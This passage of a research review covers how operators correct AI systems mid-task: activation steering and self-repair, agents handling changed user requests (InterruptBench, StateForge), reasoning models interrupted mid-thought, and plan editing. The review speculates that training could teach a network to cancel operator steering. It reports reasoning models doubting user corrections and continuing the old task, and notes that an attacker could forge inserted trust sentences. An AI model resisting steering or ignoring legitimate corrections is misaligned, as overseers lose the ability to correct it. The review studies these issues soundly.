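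Redundancy explains why some deletions fail. Rushing and Nanda describe attention heads that can each copy a name to the right place, with a later head doing so if an earlier one has not. Ahmad and colleagues' results suggest that other apparent backups are counterweights. Redundancy explains less about steering, because steering adds a signal and leaves every part of the network in place.

Error correction is the best-supported explanation of resistance to steering. It fits both the basins and the unsteered model's response to off-topic text. Training a model to continue text sensibly plausibly helps it recover from a bad start, since people's writing also includes mistakes followed by corrections. Rushing and Nanda discuss a broader version of this idea, in which each layer's input is an approximate answer and the layer reduces the remaining error. They also list evidence against it, such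 as components that no later component seems to replace.

None of these experiments shows that a model has a motive to resist editing. Self-repair appears in models that learned only to predict text, without anyone editing them. If Llama-3.3-70B's restarts were a response to the steering, the model should have restarted more often when steered than when it read off-topic text without steering, but it restarted less often. The unexplained half of the recovery could come from an internal mechanism that counteracts steering, but that would not show a motive. The experiments also included no reward for defeating an operator that could have produced one.

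Training could create an incentive to counteract steering. If developers rewarded a robot for finishing its task while an operator's steering slowed it down, the incentive would be the same as with overrides that reduce reward. If the software always adds the same vector u, the network might learn to cancel it simply by subtracting u in the next layer. McKenzie and colleagues trained a smaller model on written examples of self-correction and found that it restarted more often but was no more likely to succeed when it did. They did not steer the model during that training, and they describe training under active steering as an open question.

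What an operator can do about the resistance depends on its cause. If other parts of the network act as a counterweight, the operator can make the change somewhat stronger. If the activations sit in a basin, the change must be large enough to move them out of it, but not much larger. If the model is returning to its instructions, the operator should correct the instructions as well. A network that has learned to cancel one particular vector might still respond to a different one, but if it has learned to cancel steering in general, the developers would have to change how they train it.

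## Changing a software agent's goal or plan in mid-task

A software agent is a language model with tools for acting on websites, files and other programs. At each step it reads its instructions and the history of the session, chooses an action, such as a click or a file edit, and adds the result to the history. Much of its state is therefore text: the instructions, the conversation, the plan and any notes it has made. The rest is outside the agent, in the websites and files it has already changed.

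An operator can read most of this state and could in principle rewrite it, but people usually just send another message. The message is an instruction rather than an edit, because it adds the new goal without removing the old one. The agent has to work out what else the change affects.

### Cups instead of bowls

Suppose a user asks a shopping agent for six bowls, lids that fit them and a tea towel. The order must cost at most £60 and reach the user's sister by Friday. The agent puts the bowls (£30), the lids (£8) and the towel (£7) in the basket, enters a code that takes £3 off bowls, and fills in the sister's address. It records that the total is £42, that £18 is left and that standard delivery will arrive on Thursday. Then the user asks for cups instead of bowls.

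| The agent must | What this covers |
|---|---|
| Revise | The goal, the rest of the plan, the note about the budget, the delivery estimate |
| Undo | The bowls, the lids and the discount code |
| Keep | The tea towel, the address, the £60 limit and the Friday deadline |

The user mentioned only the bowls, but the agent has to remove the lids too, because it chose them to fit the bowls. The outdated budget note is easy to miss. With only the towel in the basket, £53 is left for cups, but an agent that relies on its note will look for cups under £18. If the agent has already paid, it has to cancel the order, because emptying the basket won't undo the purchase.

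*From Watching to Steering* (2026), a paper on coding agents, proposes an interface that would let people change or reject a single action, immediately see which later steps this affects, and keep the work they have already checked.

### InterruptBench

Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, built a benchmark called InterruptBench to test how agents handle such messages. It uses 165 tasks on five kinds of website: a forum, a code-hosting site, a shop, a shop's management system and a map. Claude Opus 4.5 rewrote each task as an opening request and a later message, in three ways:

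- **Addition:** the request lacks a detail, and the message supplies it.
- **Revision:** the request contains a mistake, and the message corrects it.
- **Retraction:** the request contains an extra condition, and the message withdraws it.

The request and the message together had to mean the same as the original task, so the original answers still applied. The message also had to be necessary for reaching the right answer. The researchers checked every item by hand.

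The software first ran the agent on the opening request alone and counted its actions to decide when to interrupt it. It then replayed the first 60% of that run, inserted the message and let the agent continue, without resetting the website.

The table shows how often six models met the final request. Figures in brackets are for runs in which the agent never received the messages. The first three columns are calculated from the paper's counts of successes and failures. In the last column, each task had three messages of mixed types.

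| Model | Addition | Revision | Retraction | Three messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% (13%) | 54% (2%) | 52% (30%) | 42% (5%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% (13%) | 41% (4%) | 39% (26%) | 41% (4%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38% (8%) | 37% (5%) | 38% (18%) | 39% (5%) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 30% (12%) | 26% (2%) | 30% (16%) | 21% (5%) |
| Qwen3 | 27% (8%) | 26% (1%) | 28% (20%) | 24% (4%) |
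| Mistral Large 3 | 22% (8%) | 18% (2%) | 19% (13%) | 14% (3%) |

All six models used the messages. This was clearest after a revision, where ignoring the message almost always led to failure. Many of the retraction messages were probably not strictly necessary, given the high figures in brackets. For example, Opus met the final request in 30% of tasks without being told that the user had dropped a condition.

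Agents that adapted usually did so quickly. After an addition, Opus had completed about 50% of the tasks within ten actions and 55% within thirty.

In one task on the map site, the user asked whether walking or driving to a university would take longer, then added that the trip would start from a place called Randyland. In a failed run, the agent left the old starting point in the route form and so reported times for the wrong journey. In a successful run, it changed the form and had the site recalculate the route. When a request changes, the agent has to update both the website and its own answer.

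Zou and colleagues also counted the actions each model took and the tokens, or word fragments, it wrote. After an addition, the average number of actions changed by less than one for every model, compared with the run without the message. The increase in tokens varied much more, from 38 for Qwen3 to 1,699 for Haiku, and most of Haiku's increase came from tasks it failed both times. After a retraction, every model needed fewer actions, about eight fewer for Opus. But in the comparison runs, the models were pursuing an incomplete or mistaken request, so these figures don't show whether continuing takes fewer actions or tokens than starting again with the right request.

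The timing of the message had no consistent effect. Opus succeeded in 47% of tasks when the message came a fifth of the way through and 57% when it came four fifths of the way through, while Sonnet's success rate fell from 47% to 42%.

When agents received three messages during a task, their success rate mostly rose after each one. Opus went from 5% with no messages to 21%, 36% and then 42%. The agents had all the necessary information only after the third message, so the increase is not evidence that they get better at handling interruptions. DeepSeek's success rate did not rise after the third message, although it needed that message to get the answer right. Four of the six models also did worse after three messages than after any single one, but the tasks were worded differently, so the comparison is rough.

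The benchmark's main weakness is that no agent received the complete request at the start. Opus fails 45% of tasks after an addition, but without that comparison it is unclear whether the cause is the interruption or the difficulty of the tasks. The success rates are also out of date, since the models are from 2025.

### Requests that linger in the conversation

*When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) supplies the missing comparison with newer models. The researchers presented each of 125 tasks, in areas such as programming, mathematics and database queries, both as a single complete request and as a conversation in which a simulated user added, replaced and withdrew requirements. Both versions ended with the same task.

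All eight models did much worse after the conversations. They fully solved 58% to 64% of the tasks when given the complete request, but 18% to 26% after the conversations with the most changes. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 59% to 18%, and GPT-5.4 from 61% to 22%.

Conversation length alone does not explain the loss. The average score was 0.47 out of 1 in conversations with changes of mind, but 0.73 in a control with equally long conversations and no changes, close to the 0.78 for a single request.

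Zhang and colleagues point out that an outdated requirement can survive in the conclusions an agent has drawn from it, as the bowls do in the note about £18. Summarizing the conversation does not reliably help, because a summary may keep both the old value and the new one. Their system, StateForge, keeps a list of current requirements and removes withdrawn items along with any conclusions that depended on them. It raised one model's average score from 0.37 to 0.47. However, simpler recaps that used as much computing did about as well, so the gain may come from restating the task rather than tracking dependencies.

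Giving the model a perfect list of the final requirements raised the score to 0.55, still well below the 0.78 for a single complete request. The old conversation lowered the score even when the model had the correct goal. For a task that only requires an answer, a user who has changed their mind several times may therefore get better results by starting a new conversation and restating the whole request. A shopping agent starting over would also need to know what is already in the basket.

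Most of these tasks did not involve acting while the user was still changing the request. In a smaller test with live tools, changes of mind lowered the partial-credit score by 0.10, but restating the full request at the end removed the loss.

### Interrupting a model while it thinks

A correction may also arrive while a model is still writing out its reasoning. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, interrupted open-weight models at different points in their reasoning on mathematics and programming problems. They found three main types of failure:

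- **Reasoning leakage.** When the software forced a model to stop thinking and answer, the model sometimes went on reasoning inside the answer, which could be up to ten times its usual length. In programming tasks, it reasoned in the comments of the code.
- **Panic.** When told to hurry, some models stopped reasoning almost at once and gave a wrong answer. Accuracy on hard problems fell by up to 30%.
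- **Self-doubt.** When told that the problem had changed, models often questioned the correction and went on solving the old version. This accounted for roughly 80% of the errors after such updates.

Corrections lowered accuracy most, by up to 60%, when they came late in the reasoning. In one example, the user corrected a range of scores to start at 1 instead of 0. The model reread the original problem, which had the 0, and began generating arguments against the correction, although it had been instructed to expect updates.

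Wu and colleagues reduced self-doubt by adding a few sentences to the model's reasoning, written in its own voice, saying it had verified that the update came from the user. This solved the problem on the two easier sets of mathematics problems but only partly on harder mathematics and programming. It worked slightly better than sending the correction as a new user message. Like the corrections to robots' written reasoning, the method inserts the change into reasoning already under way. It also removes a useful caution, because an attacker who could insert the same sentences would gain the same trust.

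The main tests used fairly small models that answered a single question without tools. An agent that doubts a correction in the middle of a purchase might also act on the old request before it finishes reasoning.

### Letting people edit the plan

Some agents show the user a plan before they act. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether editing the plan helps. In the study, 248 people used an agent based on GPT-3.5-turbo for six simulated everyday tasks, such as changing currency, booking a flight and planning a trip. Some could edit the plan, some could approve or correct each action as the agent carried it out, some could do both, and some could do neither.

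| What people could change | Average plan quality (1 to 5) | Tasks carried out correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.8 | 54% |
| The plan | 3.6 | 47% |
| The actions | 3.8 | 53% |
| Both | 3.7 | 56% |

Editing made the plans slightly worse on average, mainly because people lowered the quality of all three plans, out of six, that were perfect at the start. Editing helped with the currency task, where the plan had put two transactions into a step that could hold only one. The agent always missed one of them without edits, but completed the task in 10% to 13% of cases with edits. The overall differences in correct results were not statistically significant.

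Correcting the agent's actions helped more clearly in the trip task, where the plan was sound but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Success rose from about 5% to 22%. He et al. conclude that stepping in during execution helps more consistently than editing the plan. A person can compare an actual itinerary with the request, but a flaw in a plan is harder to see. Among participants who could not edit the plans, 79% to 97% trusted each of the three flawed ones.

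Taking part did not make people more confident either. Those who edited plans were less confident in the plans, those who corrected actions were less confident in the execution, and both groups reported a higher workload. People were no better at telling good plans from bad ones, so their lower confidence did not reflect better judgment of the plans. The model was also weak by current standards. A stronger one would presumably make fewer mistakes for people to fix and produce more good plans that their edits could make worse.

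People in this study could not return to the plan once the agent had started. *Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) removed that restriction for an agent that helps scientists with research. The plan sits in a shared document, where the scientist can assign each step to the agent or to themselves, run a few steps, correct the output and then change the rest. In a laboratory study, 16 researchers could steer it better than they could steer a chat-based assistant, and found it just as easy to use. Seven others used it in their own work for a week. These results favour flexible plans, but they concern control and ease of use more than the quality of the research.

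*Magentic-UI* (2025), from Microsoft Research, describes a web agent with similar joint planning and "action guards", which require the user's approval before sensitive actions. Guards address a different problem from plan editing, because they interrupt the user only when a mistake would be serious.

### How often people step in

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, interrupted it fairly rarely. New users did so in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%, a turn being the agent's work on one prompt. New users let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for experienced users, who seem to have replaced routine approval with watching and stepping in.

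Only 5% of the interruptions were meant to change the requirements. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow or doing too much. Claude itself sorted the interruptions into these categories.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) studied almost 18,000 sessions that open-source developers had agreed to share. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns but objected to the result after about 46% of prompts, so most corrections came after the agent had stopped. Users changed their goal in only 5% to 8% of sessions, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote.

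The two sources disagree about whether the agent asks for guidance more often than users interrupt it. Anthropic reports that Claude Code does, particularly on complex tasks. Baumann and colleagues found that it asked in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted. They studied volunteers who logged their work in public, so their users and tasks may have differed from Anthropic's. The two teams may also have counted questions differently.

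Complete changes of goal may thus be less common than InterruptBench's equal division into three types suggests, at least in programming. Shopping may be different, because people often discover what they want by watching the agent work. Participants in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) often didn't mention preferences, such as the brand of toothpaste, until they saw the agent go against those preferences.

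### What carries over from shared control

Users of robot arms often could not tell which object the software had inferred, and users of software agents likewise trusted flawed plans that looked plausible. Both kinds of system also treat a lack of input as approval. An agent that no longer asks for approval keeps working while its user is looking elsewhere, and many arms keep moving after the user releases the joystick.

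If the user takes over and removes the six bowls from the basket by hand, the agent's history still shows them there. The software should add the user's clicks to that history, as DeepMind's researchers did with the actions of people who took over their simulated agents.

The findings on control apply less clearly to software agents. Robot users felt a weaker sense of agency as the arm took over more, but the people who took part in planning and execution with a software agent became less confident.

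Continuous blending has no counterpart in software agents. A robot arm can move in a direction halfway between two others, but an agent that averaged an order for six cups with one for six bowls would buy three of each, which matches neither order. The nearest equivalent is to divide the steps of a task between the user and the agent, as in Cocoa. The arbitration weight α is then 0 or 1 for each step, and the user's influence depends on which steps they keep.

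Many of a software agent's actions are also easier to reverse than a robot arm's. An agent can empty a basket or restore a file, but an arm that spills tea cannot undo the spill. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its public interface are irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Operators have to correct those actions before they happen. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), the agent reads a queued message only after its running tools have finished, while an interruption discards the rest of the turn. A user who sees the shopping agent about to pay for the bowls should therefore interrupt it first and explain about the cups afterwards.
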